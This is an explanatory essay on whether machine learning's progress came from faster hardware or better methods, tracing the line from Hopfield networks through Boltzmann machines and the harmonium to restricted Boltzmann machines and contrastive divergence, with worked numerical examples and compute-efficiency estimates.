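# Has machine learning progressed fast? Restricted Boltzmann machines, deep belief networks and the role of computing power

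## What is the dispute, and what would count as fast progress?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that fit themselves to data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its most successful tools since about 2012 have been artificial neural networks, which are large collections of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable connections. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Most researchers had given up on neural networks by the late 1990s. Interest revived around 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two colleagues published the deep belief network, which has many layers. They trained it one layer at a time, treating each pair of adjacent layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a two-layer model that Paul Smolensky had published in 1986 under the name harmonium.

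The network that restarted the field was built by stacking components that were twenty years old. Some observers infer that ideas in machine learning advance slowly and that faster computers account for most of the progress. Others reply that small changes of method made the old ideas usable, and that better methods have since cut the computation needed for a given result many times over. The two sides disagree partly about history and partly because they use the word "fast" for different things.

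### How a neural network learns

A unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products, and applies a fixed function f to the total. With inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the total is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and the output is y = f(z). Older networks mostly used a smooth S-shaped curve for f. A common later choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function has to be non-linear, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can.

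Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The output layer gives the answer, such as one score per category of object. Any layer in between is called a hidden layer.

Training is the search for weights that make the error small. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would grow as that weight increased, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For example, suppose a unit multiplies its input by a single weight of 0.5. If the input is 2 and the target is 3, the output is 1. If the error is half the squared difference, it is 2, and the gradient is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient raises the weight to 0.9 and the output to 1.8, which reduces the error to 0.72. Training repeats this for every weight over many examples.

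In a deep network a weight near the bottom affects the error only through everything above it. Backpropagation is the bookkeeping that deals with this. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in the review article *Deep Learning*, describe it as a practical application of the chain rule of calculus, which works from the top layer down:

1. At an output unit, the derivative of the error with respect to the output y is y − t, where t is the target.
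2. Multiplying that by the slope of f gives the derivative with respect to the unit's total, z.
3. For a unit one layer down, the derivative with respect to its output is a sum over all the units it feeds: each connecting weight times the derivative found in step 2.
4. The gradient for any single weight is the output of the unit below it times the derivative for the total of the unit above it.

One pass up and one pass down therefore yield the gradient for every weight in the network.

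Labelled data pairs each example with a target, the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "dog". Unlabelled data is the photographs alone. Backpropagation as researchers used it in the 1980s needed labels, and Hinton's lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* (2015), list this first among its faults, because almost all data is unlabelled. RBMs learn from unlabelled data, which was much of their appeal.

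A network can do well on its training examples by fitting quirks specific to them, and then fail on new examples. Researchers therefore leave some examples out of training and use them to test the network. Training error is the error on the training examples, and test error is the error on the examples left out. Researchers normally base claims of progress on test error.

The last basic quantity is compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues use a common approximation that a language model's training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. Training a model with a billion weights on 17 billion word fragments therefore takes about 10²⁰ FLOP.

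### Dates

*On the Origin of Deep Learning* (Wang and Raj, 2017) gives the dates for the Hopfield network, the Boltzmann machine, the harmonium and the deep belief network.

- 1982: John Hopfield publishes the Hopfield network.
- 1985: Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley publish the Boltzmann machine.
- 1986: Smolensky publishes the harmonium, later known as the RBM.
- 1986: David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams publish their paper on backpropagation.
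- 2002: Hinton publishes contrastive divergence, a fast training rule for RBMs.
- 2006: Hinton and colleagues publish the deep belief network.
- 2012: AlexNet, a deep network from Hinton's group, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest.
- 2017: Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### The argument that hardware did it

James Somers brought the sceptical view to a wide audience in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). He wrote that deep learning comes down to backpropagation, and that the 1986 paper had already shown backpropagation could train a network with several layers. It took another 26 years for computers to become powerful enough to fulfil that promise. He concluded that the boom might be the end of a revolution, with its one big idea nearly exhausted.

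Andrej Karpathy, a deep-learning researcher, made the hardware half of the case more concretely in a 2022 forum post, *nature of progress in deep learning*. He pointed out that AlexNet's design and training procedure would have looked very familiar to Yann LeCun, who was training similar networks in 1989. Karpathy was inclined to credit the jump of 2012 to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to the people who built the tools for collecting and labelling a million images. A contribution to the debate among AI-safety writers, *Implementing old methods more vigorously is more or less exactly what got* modern deep learning started, makes the same point in its title. AlexNet used convolutions (copies of one small feature detector applied all over the image), ReLUs and backpropagation, none of which its makers invented.

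The argument is that better computers explain why the methods of 1986 gave disappointing results in 1990 but superb ones in 2012. The methods had hardly changed in that time, while computers had improved enormously. The revival of 2006 seems to fit too, because RBMs were as old as the backpropagation paper. Hinton, an insider, also described the computers of 1986 as "millions of times too slow" in his slides.

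### The argument that methods did it

The comparison works only if the methods stayed the same, and the slide that supplies that figure weakens the sceptic's case that they did. On it, Hinton gives four reasons why backpropagation failed in 1986. Labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and computers were millions of times too slow, but the methods were also at fault, because researchers set the starting weights badly and used the wrong non-linear function.

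The last two are errors of method, and correcting them requires no better hardware. A researcher in 1986 could have drawn the starting weights from a different range, or replaced the S-shaped curve with the ReLU, max(0, z), if anyone had known to. LeCun and colleagues also report that the ReLU typically learns much faster in networks with many layers. These changes are minor as ideas, but they may decide whether a deep network trains at all. However, the slide is a participant's judgement in hindsight, and it gives sizes only for the shortages of data and computing power, so it cannot settle how much each of the four mattered.

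Even the sceptics tend to give new algorithms some credit. A 2017 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *Machine learning*, attributes the comeback partly to "some new learning algorithms" but mainly to the fast processors developed for computer games. The dispute is over how much of the comeback was due to the processors rather than the algorithms.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They put the hardware gain over the same period at a factor of 11, assuming the original pace of Moore's law. This is strong evidence that methods improved after 2012, but it doesn't cover 1986 to 2006, the years the sceptic usually has in mind.

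Two thought experiments would largely settle the dispute. One gives today's computers to someone who knows only the methods of 1986, and the other gives the computers of 1986 to someone who knows today's methods. Modern results in the first would prove the sceptic right, and modern results in the second would prove him wrong. If neither produced them, progress required both better methods and more computing power, and there is no clear way to say which contributed more. Hernandez and Brown considered something like the first experiment, asking what an elite team of 2012 could have done with far more compute, but dropped it because the result can't be observed. The nearest substitute they could think of was to recruit clever physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing of modern machine learning and keep recent results from them, which would be very expensive.

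### Three meanings of "fast"

Somers was mostly counting ideas. By that measure, the field moves fast if it produces many important new ideas per decade, and the years between the harmonium and the deep belief network look slow. But ideas are hard to date and count. According to Hinton's slides, several people independently invented backpropagation in the 1970s and 1980s, and Wang and Raj date it to Paul Werbos in 1974, so the "1986 idea" may be twelve years older than its famous paper. There is also no agreed way to decide whether a better choice of starting weights is an idea or a detail, and a count doesn't measure how important each idea is.

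Most people outside the field judge progress by each year's lower error rates and new abilities. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 kinds of object a picture showed. AlexNet was wrong 16.4% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the best rival system on Hinton's slides. That was fast progress by any standard, but the error rates don't show what caused it, because methods, computers, data and spending all affect them. Gains in accuracy are also hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown note that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The first gain cuts errors about 500-fold, and the second cuts them by less than half.

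The remaining option is to fix a result and measure how much compute it takes to reach it each year. If the figure falls, then methods (or data) improved, whatever happened to the price of chips. Of these measures, only this one separates the two explanations, which is why so much of the argument now relies on it. But nobody can track the compute needed for a result until somebody has reached it, so the measure leaves out the advance that first made the result possible. Hernandez and Brown suspect that these uncounted advances are the larger part of progress. They guess that a 2013 program for playing video games, if scaled up, might have needed at least 1,000 times more compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the system that beat a world champion in 2016. If this guess is even roughly right, measured reductions in compute understate how much methods have contributed.

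Progress can easily be fast by one of these measures and slow by another. A field might produce only one good idea in ten years, but that idea might cut the computation needed for a given result a hundredfold. Or its results might improve greatly just because computers got bigger. A sceptic can therefore be right that the ideas are old but wrong that hardware explains the progress.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

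Researchers compare methods with hardware by converting an improvement in method into the amount of compute it replaces. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as how much extra training compute would have raised performance by the same amount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain as a function of compute. If the old method uses compute C, and the new method matches its performance with compute C / f(C), then the gain is f(C).

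Suppose the old method needs 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some test error and a new one needs 1 × 10²⁰, a gain of 4. A laboratory that has been training with the old method on 10²⁰ FLOP switches to the new one and increases its compute tenfold, to 10²¹ FLOP. If the gain is still 4 at that size, the old method would have needed 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to do as well, forty times what the laboratory started with.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods in use. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, because training compute grew 300,000-fold and methods became about 25 times more efficient. They call this estimate speculative.

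Because the factors multiply, people usually divide the credit using logarithms. In the laboratory's case, log 4 / log 40 is about 0.38, so 38% of the improvement is credited to the new method and 62% to the extra compute. In Hernandez and Brown's estimate, the same calculation credits methods with about 20%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, argues in its Gradient Updates newsletter that much of the fall in compute requirements may come from better training data, so "algorithmic progress" is probably the wrong name for it.

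A harder problem is that the gain may differ with scale, which is why Gundlach and colleagues write it as f(C) rather than a single number. If a more demanding target needs 10²² FLOP with the old method and 10²¹ with the new one, the gain there is 10, and the laboratory's effective compute has grown a hundredfold rather than forty-fold, with the same method and budget as before. Such an improvement is called scale-dependent, and Gundlach and colleagues find evidence that the transformer was a scale-dependent improvement over the LSTM, the leading language-model design before it. Both camps can claim the extra factor of 2.5, because it required both the new method and the bigger computer.

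## How did the Hopfield network lead to the restricted Boltzmann machine?

The RBM that Hinton reused in 2006 came out of four years of work, from 1982, when Hopfield published his network, to 1986, when Smolensky described the harmonium. If progress is measured by new ideas per decade, it was fast in those years and slow afterwards.

All three models assign a number, called the energy, to every possible state of the network. The network tends to end up in states with low energy, so the problem is always to choose weights that give the right states low energy.

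### Hopfield's memory

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, was looking for a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. For example, typing "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, even with the name misspelt. Similarly, a ball rolling in a hilly landscape loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom of the valley it started in. The valley floor represents a memory, and a point on the slope above it represents a partial or damaged copy.

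Hopfield's network has N units, and the state s of each unit is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). A weight wᵢⱼ joins each pair of units i and j, and it has the same value in both directions. At random moments, one at a time, each unit adds up the weights from the units that are on:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

It turns on if this total is above a threshold, which Hopfield usually set to zero, and turns off if the total is below it. If the two are equal, it stays as it is. With a threshold of zero, the energy of the whole network is

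E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum counts every pair of units once. Two units that are both on therefore lower the energy if their weight is positive and raise it if their weight is negative.

The update rule can never raise the energy. When unit i changes its state by Δsᵢ, only the pairs that include unit i contribute differently, so the energy changes by

ΔE = −Δsᵢ × zᵢ

A unit can only switch on when its total zᵢ is positive and only switch off when zᵢ is negative, so Δsᵢ always has the same sign as zᵢ when the unit switches. Their product is then positive, and the energy falls. There are only 2ᴺ states, so the energy can't go on falling forever and the network must come to rest.

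This argument holds only if the weight between each pair of units is the same in both directions. Hopfield also simulated 30 units with random, unequal weights and found that they usually settled into a stable state anyway, though some runs alternated between two states or wandered among a few.

To store a set of patterns, Hopfield set each weight by a formula:

wᵢⱼ = Σ (2sᵢ − 1)(2sⱼ − 1)

In this sum, each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same state in that pattern and subtracts 1 if they differ. One pass over the patterns sets all the weights, with no gradual training.

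### Four units by hand

For example, a network of four units can store the single pattern 1100, in which the first two units are on. Units 1 and 2 are in the same state, and so are units 3 and 4, so w₁₂ and w₃₄ are both +1. The other four weights are −1.

Now start the network from a damaged copy, 1110. The pairs that are on have weights +1, −1 and −1, so the energy is +1. The totals are:

- Unit 1: w₁₂ + w₁₃ = 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays on.
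- Unit 2: w₁₂ + w₂₃ = 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays on.
- Unit 3: w₁₃ + w₂₃ = −1 − 1 = −2, so it turns off.
- Unit 4: w₁₄ + w₂₄ + w₃₄ = −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so it stays off.

In any update order, only unit 3 can change, and it turns off. That gives 1100, which has an energy of −1, and no unit changes after that. The fragment 1000 also leads to 1100, because unit 2 has a total of +1 and switches on.

The state 1010 is harder, since it is two flips away from the stored pattern. If unit 3 updates first, the network ends at 1100. If unit 1 updates first, it ends at 0011, which is the stored pattern with every unit flipped. The formula always stores this flipped version too.

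Storing a second pattern, 1010, shows how memories interfere. Units 1 and 2 agree in the first pattern and differ in the second, so w₁₂ becomes 1 − 1 = 0. Without the link that completed the fragment 1000, the network now gets stuck at 1000.

This interference limits how many patterns a network can hold. In a network of N units that stores n patterns, about half the units are on in each pattern, so a stored pattern pushes each unit toward its correct state with a total strength of about N/2. The other n − 1 patterns together add noise with a typical size of √((n − 1)N/2). With 100 units and 10 patterns, the correct push is 50 and the noise is about 21. Hopfield calculated that each unit would then have about a 0.009 probability of being wrong, which leaves about 40% of the patterns free of errors. In his simulation, 60% were free of errors.

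When Hopfield stored 5 patterns in a network of 100 units, recall was almost always perfect. With 15 patterns, about half came back with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest turned into something quite different. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N units. Adding patterns beyond the limit ruins the old memories along with the new ones. The network also has some stable states that nobody stored. When Hopfield stored 5 patterns in 30 units and started from random states, about 10% of the runs ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

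A Hopfield network can therefore recall the patterns stored in it, but it has no extra units to represent anything else.

### Adding randomness

In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) used the energy for a different purpose. They wanted a network that could find the most plausible interpretation of an input, such as an image, when there are many weak clues and no interpretation satisfies them all. Each unit represents a hypothesis, each weight is a clue that two hypotheses go together or conflict, and the energy measures how badly a combination of hypotheses violates the clues.

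For a memory, stopping in the nearest valley is the right behaviour. For interpretation it's a fault, because the nearest valley may be a poor one and the network needs the deepest. Ackley and colleagues got round this by making the updates random. A unit whose total, less its threshold, is z turns on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

T, the temperature, sets how random the updates are. A unit with a total of −2 still turns on 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, so the network sometimes climbs out of a valley. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes Hopfield's.

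If the network runs for long enough at a fixed temperature, it reaches equilibrium. It keeps changing state, but the share of time it spends in each state settles down and no longer depends on where it started. That share follows the Boltzmann distribution from physics:

P(state) = e^(−E/T) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all possible states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The four-unit network that stores only 1100 has sixteen states, few enough to calculate each probability exactly.

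| Energy | States | Share of time at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1100 and 0011 | 40.2% | 70.8% | 95.5% |
| 0 | all off, or one unit on | 37.0% | 23.9% | 4.4% |
| 1 | the other pairs, or three units on | 21.8% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | all on | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

At a low temperature, the network spends nearly all its time in good states but takes a long time to move from one valley to another, while at a high temperature it moves freely but barely favors good states over bad ones. Ackley and colleagues therefore started at a high temperature and lowered it gradually, a technique called simulated annealing after the slow cooling of metals.

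### Hidden units and the learning rule

The Boltzmann machine also has hidden units. The data fixes the states of the visible units, and the hidden units are free to represent whatever helps explain the data.

Ackley and colleagues gave an example where hidden units are necessary. Suppose that an even number of three visible units is always on, so that the only patterns are 000, 011, 101 and 110, all equally common. Each unit is on half the time and each pair is on together a quarter of the time, just as with three independent coin tosses. Weights between pairs of visible units therefore can't capture the regularity, but a hidden unit connected to all three can help to represent it.

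Training has a new aim as well. A Hopfield network stores particular patterns, whereas a Boltzmann machine should produce patterns, when left to run by itself, as often as they occur in the data. Ackley and colleagues measured the mismatch as

G = Σ P(v) ln( P(v) / P′(v) )

where P(v) is how often the visible pattern v occurs in the data and P′(v) is how often the free-running network produces it. G is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

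To reduce G, the training program needs to know how each weight affects the probability of a state. From the Boltzmann distribution, ln P = −E/T − ln Z. Raising wᵢⱼ increases the first term by 1/T per unit of weight if units i and j are both on, and otherwise leaves it alone. Its effect on ln Z is the average of the same quantity over all states, which is 1/T times the share of time the two units are on together. Averaging over the data gives the rule

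Δwᵢⱼ = ε (pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is how often units i and j are on together when the visible units are held, or clamped, at values from the data, p′ᵢⱼ is how often they are on together when the network runs freely, and ε is a small step size.

Suppose the data for the four-unit network consists of 1100 and 0011 in equal parts, and all the weights start at zero. When the network runs freely, each pair of units is on together a quarter of the time. In the data, units 1 and 2 are on together half the time, so their weight rises in proportion to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Units 1 and 3 are never on together, so their weight falls in proportion to 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The first step therefore gives all six weights the same signs as Hopfield's formula. But Hopfield's formula adds the same amount for a pattern however well the network already stores it, while the Boltzmann rule subtracts how often each pair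 is on together when the network runs freely, so the weights stop changing once those frequencies match the data.

Fourteen of the sixteen patterns in this example never occur in the data, and only infinitely large weights would give them a probability of exactly zero. Ackley and colleagues avoided this problem by flipping some of the data's bits at random.

The rule changes each weight based only on the two units it joins, yet the change improves the whole network, including the hidden units. *Boltzmann Machines*, a reading on Hinton's course page, points out that the rule, unlike backpropagation, does not need to pass error derivatives from layer to layer.

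### Why it was so slow

Both averages in the rule are taken at equilibrium. For each small change to the weights, the program has to bring the network to equilibrium with the visible units clamped to the data and count how often each pair of units is on together. It then has to release the visible units, bring the network to equilibrium again and repeat the count.

The encoder problem shows how much computation this took. Ackley and colleagues connected two groups of four visible units through only two hidden units. One unit in each group was on at a time, and the network had to learn a two-bit code so that the same unit would be on in both groups. One learning cycle took eight coolings with the data clamped and eight without. Each cooling, with the counting that followed, gave every free unit about 20 chances to change, so a cycle took about 1,900 unit updates. The median run needed 110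 cycles, or roughly 210,000 updates, to find four codes. The slowest of 250 runs took 1,810 cycles.

For eight codes and three hidden units, the median was 1,570 cycles. Each cycle was also longer, so the total was about 11 million updates, roughly fifty times as many as for four codes. Four of the 20 runs had not found all eight codes after 4,000 cycles. Using the fewest possible hidden units made these problems unusually hard. A larger network had 40 units in each group and nearly twice as many hidden units as it needed, though still only 90 units in all. It learned to complete 98.6% of its test patterns.

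Learning also makes equilibrium harder to reach. In the four-unit network at a temperature of 1, updating unit 2 moves the network out of state 1100 27% of the time. With weights ten times larger, it would do so about once in 22,000 updates. Training usually enlarges the weights, so the network takes longer to move between patterns as it learns them. The counts are also noisy, and the rule depends on the difference between two of them, which may be small.

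Ackley and colleagues described their algorithm as "very slow" and partly blamed this on simulating a parallel network on a computer that did one thing at a time. Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski had argued in an earlier conference paper, *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* (1983), that some aspects of intelligence need enormous computing power, and that massively parallel machines were the most plausible way to supply it. So at least some of the Boltzmann machine's inventors thought better hardware would be the remedy. That supports the sceptic's account of the 1980s, but the amount of computation per weight change also depended on the method, and a different network could reduce it.

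### Smolensky's harmonium

Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, arrived at such a network from psychology. He wanted to explain how people apply what they know to situations they have never met. For example, someone who gets a headache in a restaurant will think of asking the waitress for an aspirin, though they may have learned about headaches only at home and about restaurants only from eating in them. Smolensky proposed that the mind stores small fragments of knowledge, which he called knowledge atoms, and combines whichever ones fit, rather than storing a ready-made script for each situation.

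His network has two layers. The lower layer holds features, which describe the situation, and the upper layer holds the atoms. Each atom has a positive link to the features that should be present when it is active, a negative link to those that should be absent, and no link to the rest. There are no links between two features or between two atoms. The input fixes some of the features, and the network fills in the others.

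Smolensky scored each state by its harmony, which is energy with the sign reversed. Each active atom contributes its strength multiplied by its fit. The fit is the number of matching features minus the number of mismatching ones, divided by the atom's number of links, minus a fixed threshold. The probability of a state is proportional to e^(H/T), where H is the harmony, which is again the Boltzmann distribution. He called the machine harmonium, partly in contrast to pandemonium, a pattern-recognition system from around 1960 in which many small units also "shout" at once.

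One version answered questions about an electric circuit with two resistors in series, such as what happens to the current when one resistance rises. It had 14 features and 65 atoms, and each atom recorded a combination of changes that the laws of electricity allow. With gradual cooling it gave the right answer in 28 runs out of 30. But Smolensky worked out the atoms by hand and gave them all the same strength, so this tested the network's ability to reason but not its ability to learn.

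The harmonium's learning was limited. An atom's pattern of links stayed fixed and only its strength changed, rising when the atom matched something in the environment and falling when it matched something the network produced by itself. The Boltzmann machine learns by the same subtraction, and Smolensky credited the procedure to Hinton and Sejnowski. A modern RBM with 14 visible and 65 hidden units would learn 910 separate weights, whereas a harmonium of that size would adjust only 65 strengths. The component that Hinton used in 2006 therefore combined Smolensky's two-layer structure with a form of the Boltzmann machine's learning that adjusts each link separately.

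### What two layers make possible

An RBM has visible units v and hidden units h, all of them 0 or 1, and every connection runs between the two layers. Its energy is

E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ

The numbers aᵢ and bⱼ are biases, which make a unit more or less likely to be on regardless of the states of the other units. A bias is a threshold with the sign reversed. With the temperature set to 1, the probability of a state is P(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z.

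Now fix the visible units. Each hidden unit has a total zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ, which depends only on the visible units. The part of the energy that involves the hidden units is −h₁z₁ − h₂z₂ − …, with one hidden unit in each term. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the probability of a hidden pattern is proportional to

e^(h₁z₁) × e^(h₂z₂) × …

Each factor contains a single hidden unit. Given the visible units, then, the hidden units are independent, and knowing that one is on gives no further information about another. A connection between hidden units 1 and 2 would add a factor containing both h₁ and h₂, and the product would no longer separate. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two conditional probabilities are

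P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

P(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(aᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve as in the Boltzmann machine's update rule.

This removes the need to wait for the network to settle in the clamped half of learning. Ten hidden units have 1,024 joint states, but ten separate probabilities fully describe their distribution, and updating each unit once gives a perfect sample. Ackley and colleagues had left out the connections between hidden units in their encoder, so they could have skipped the cooling when the data were clamped. That would have saved little computation, because the clamped phase took only about a sixth of the updates in the smallest encoder.

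The free-running half takes more computation, and the two-layer structure helps less with it. A computer can update all the hidden units together, then all the visible units, and keep alternating, as Smolensky noted for the harmonium. But it may have to alternate many times before the network reaches equilibrium. Hinton's contrastive divergence of 2002 avoided this by stopping after a few steps.

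Smolensky chose two layers mainly to keep the mathematics simple. He showed that two extra atoms can replace any link between two features, and he was willing to add those units. He also worried that theorists would find networks with unrestricted connections impossible to understand.

### Who invented what

Smolensky did not invent the Boltzmann machine, though people sometimes credit him with it because he was the first to publish the RBM, which is a kind of Boltzmann machine. Fahlman and colleagues used the name "Boltzmann machine" in a paper for an AI conference in August 1983, three years before Smolensky's harmonium chapter. By June 1985, Bounds (1985) had attributed the machine to Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski in *Boltzmann Machines and Artificial Intelligence*, a British defence research memorandum.

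Smolensky developed his own approach rather than simply removing connections from the Boltzmann machine, and he presented early work on it at the same 1983 conference. Ackley and colleagues credited him, along with Stuart and Donald Geman, with independently applying statistical physics to networks of this kind. Smolensky explained in a footnote that the harmonium can be seen as a Boltzmann machine with connections only between two layers, or the Boltzmann machine as a harmonium whose atoms connect to at most two features.

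Hopfield built on earlier work. His energy function is that of the Ising model, which physicists developed in the 1920s to describe magnets as collections of tiny units pointing up or down. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick analysed a version called a spin glass, with random positive and negative links between all pairs of units. Hopfield cited their work for the fact that such a system has many stable states. He took the storage formula from earlier work by Leon Cooper, and cited William Little and Shun-ichi Amari among those who had studied the collective behaviour of large networks. Little's networks also had on/off units, but these all updated at the same time, and the timing of their signals was central. Hopfield's units updated at random moments, and he used the energy to explain why they would still settle into a stable state.

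In 2024 Hopfield and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited Hopfield with a memory that can store and reconstruct patterns, and Hinton with the Boltzmann machine, which can find characteristic features in data by itself.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long campaigned over who gets credit in the field, objected that the prize rewarded other people's ideas. He argued that Amari had published a learning network based on the Ising model in 1972, ten years before Hopfield, and that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had trained deep networks in Ukraine in the 1960s, long before the Boltzmann machine.

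The objection has some force against Hopfield, because he cited Amari's papers of 1977 and 1978 but not the one of 1972. However, Hopfield never claimed the storage formula as his own, and he based his paper's case on the energy argument and simulations of how much such a memory can hold. The complaint that Hinton overlooked earlier work is weaker, because Ivakhnenko and Lapa's networks were not probability models and had nothing like the two-phase learning rule. Their work is relevant, though, to who first trained a deep network.

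Accepting Amari's priority would make the ideas behind the RBM ten years older, so progress measured by counting ideas would be correspondingly slower. It would not shorten or explain the sixteen years between the harmonium and a fast way to train it.

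## Why did it take until 2002 to train these machines quickly?

For an RBM, the Boltzmann machine's learning rule becomes

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model)

where ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ is how often visible unit i and hidden unit j are on together. The two-layer structure makes the data term easy to compute, but the model term still requires the network to reach equilibrium.

The counts are noisy even at equilibrium. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, pointed out that the amount of noise depends on the weights, so training drifts towards weights where the noise is low. He compared this to sand on a vibrating sheet of tin, which collects where the tin is still.

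### An exact answer for ten hidden units

Yoav Freund and David Haussler of the University of California, Santa Cruz, worked on the model term ten years before Hinton's paper. Their 1992 paper, *Unsupervised learning of distributions on binary vectors using two layer networks*, gave each link in Smolensky's harmonium its own adjustable weight, which made it almost the modern RBM. They found the Boltzmann machine's learning "unacceptably slow" and attributed this to the repeated sampling, so they looked for a way to do without it.

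Freund and Haussler found a way to compute the model term exactly for small networks. The pattern of hidden units determines the probability of each visible unit, so the term reduces to a sum over all hidden patterns. But the number of patterns doubles with each hidden unit added, reaching about 10¹⁸ at sixty units. They used the exact method only up to ten units.

For larger networks, the program added hidden units one at a time. It fitted one unit to the data, altered the data to remove the pattern that unit had found, and then fitted the next unit to what was left. One test used artificial images generated by a known network of ten hidden units, which itself had an error score of 0.404. The one-at-a-time method scored 0.802, and exact training alone scored 0.425. Exact training that started from the one-at-a-time solution reached 0.405, but it was practical only because the network was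 so small.

Freund and Haussler trained sixty hidden units on real handwritten digits, using only the one-at-a-time method. The units learned local features such as lines and contrasts, and the network predicted missing pixels somewhat better than a standard statistical model. They expected the advantage to grow with "improved learning methods". In a longer report with the same title (Freund and Haussler, 1994), they considered computing only the largest terms of the sum. They showed that this amounts to a geometric problem in a closely related model, and left an efficient solution to further research.

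### Hinton's shortcut

Contrastive divergence keeps the sampling but stops it almost at once. In its simplest form, known as CD-1, each update has five steps:

1. Set the visible units to a data vector.
2. Compute each hidden unit's probability of being on, and switch it on or off at random with that probability.
3. Use these hidden states to compute the probability of each visible unit, and sample again. The result is a reconstruction of the data vector.
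4. Compute the hidden probabilities again, this time from the reconstruction.
5. Change each weight in proportion to ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction.

If the model fitted the data perfectly, this round trip would leave the overall distribution of the data unchanged. Any systematic difference between the data and the reconstructions is therefore a distortion that the weights introduce, and the update reduces it. The method also reduces noise, because each reconstruction resembles the data vector it came from and much of the random variation cancels when the program subtracts one from the other. Hinton compared this to matching patients with similar controls in a clinical trial.

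The name comes from the quantity that the rule approximately minimises. Ordinary Boltzmann learning reduces G, the mismatch between the data and the model. Hinton subtracted a second mismatch, the one between the reconstructions and the model:

CD = G(data, model) − G(reconstructions, model)

The reconstructions are one step closer to equilibrium than the data, so the difference between the two mismatches can't be negative, and it is zero only if the model is perfect. Each mismatch contains ln Z, the term that makes the model's average hard to compute, and the subtraction cancels it. The slope of what remains has two parts: the difference in step 5, and a term that arises because changing a weight also changes the reconstructions. Hinton dropped the second part because it is hard to compute.

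He justified this by experiment. He applied one update to each of 100,000 random networks with eight visible and four hidden units, small enough for exact calculation. The update almost always reduced the contrastive divergence. It made the data less probable under the model in only two of a separate set of 1,000 networks.

### One update by hand

Suppose an RBM has two visible units and one hidden unit, with all biases equal to 0 and both weights equal to 1. The data vector is (1, 0), so only the first visible unit is on.

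The hidden unit's total is 1, which gives it a probability of 0.73 of being on. Suppose it turns on. Each visible unit then also has a total of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Suppose both turn on, so the reconstruction is 11. The hidden unit's total is now 2 and its probability is 0.88. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are:

- Δw₁ = 0.1 × (1 × 0.73 − 1 × 0.88) = −0.015
- Δw₂ = 0.1 × (0 × 0.73 − 1 × 0.88) = −0.088

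The second weight falls most, because the network turned on a unit that was off in the data. The first weight should rise, but by chance it falls slightly. Averaged over every possible reconstruction, the brackets are +0.17 and −0.56. The exact rule, which uses the network at equilibrium, gives +0.16 and −0.57, so one step of sampling is nearly as good as an unlimited number in this example.

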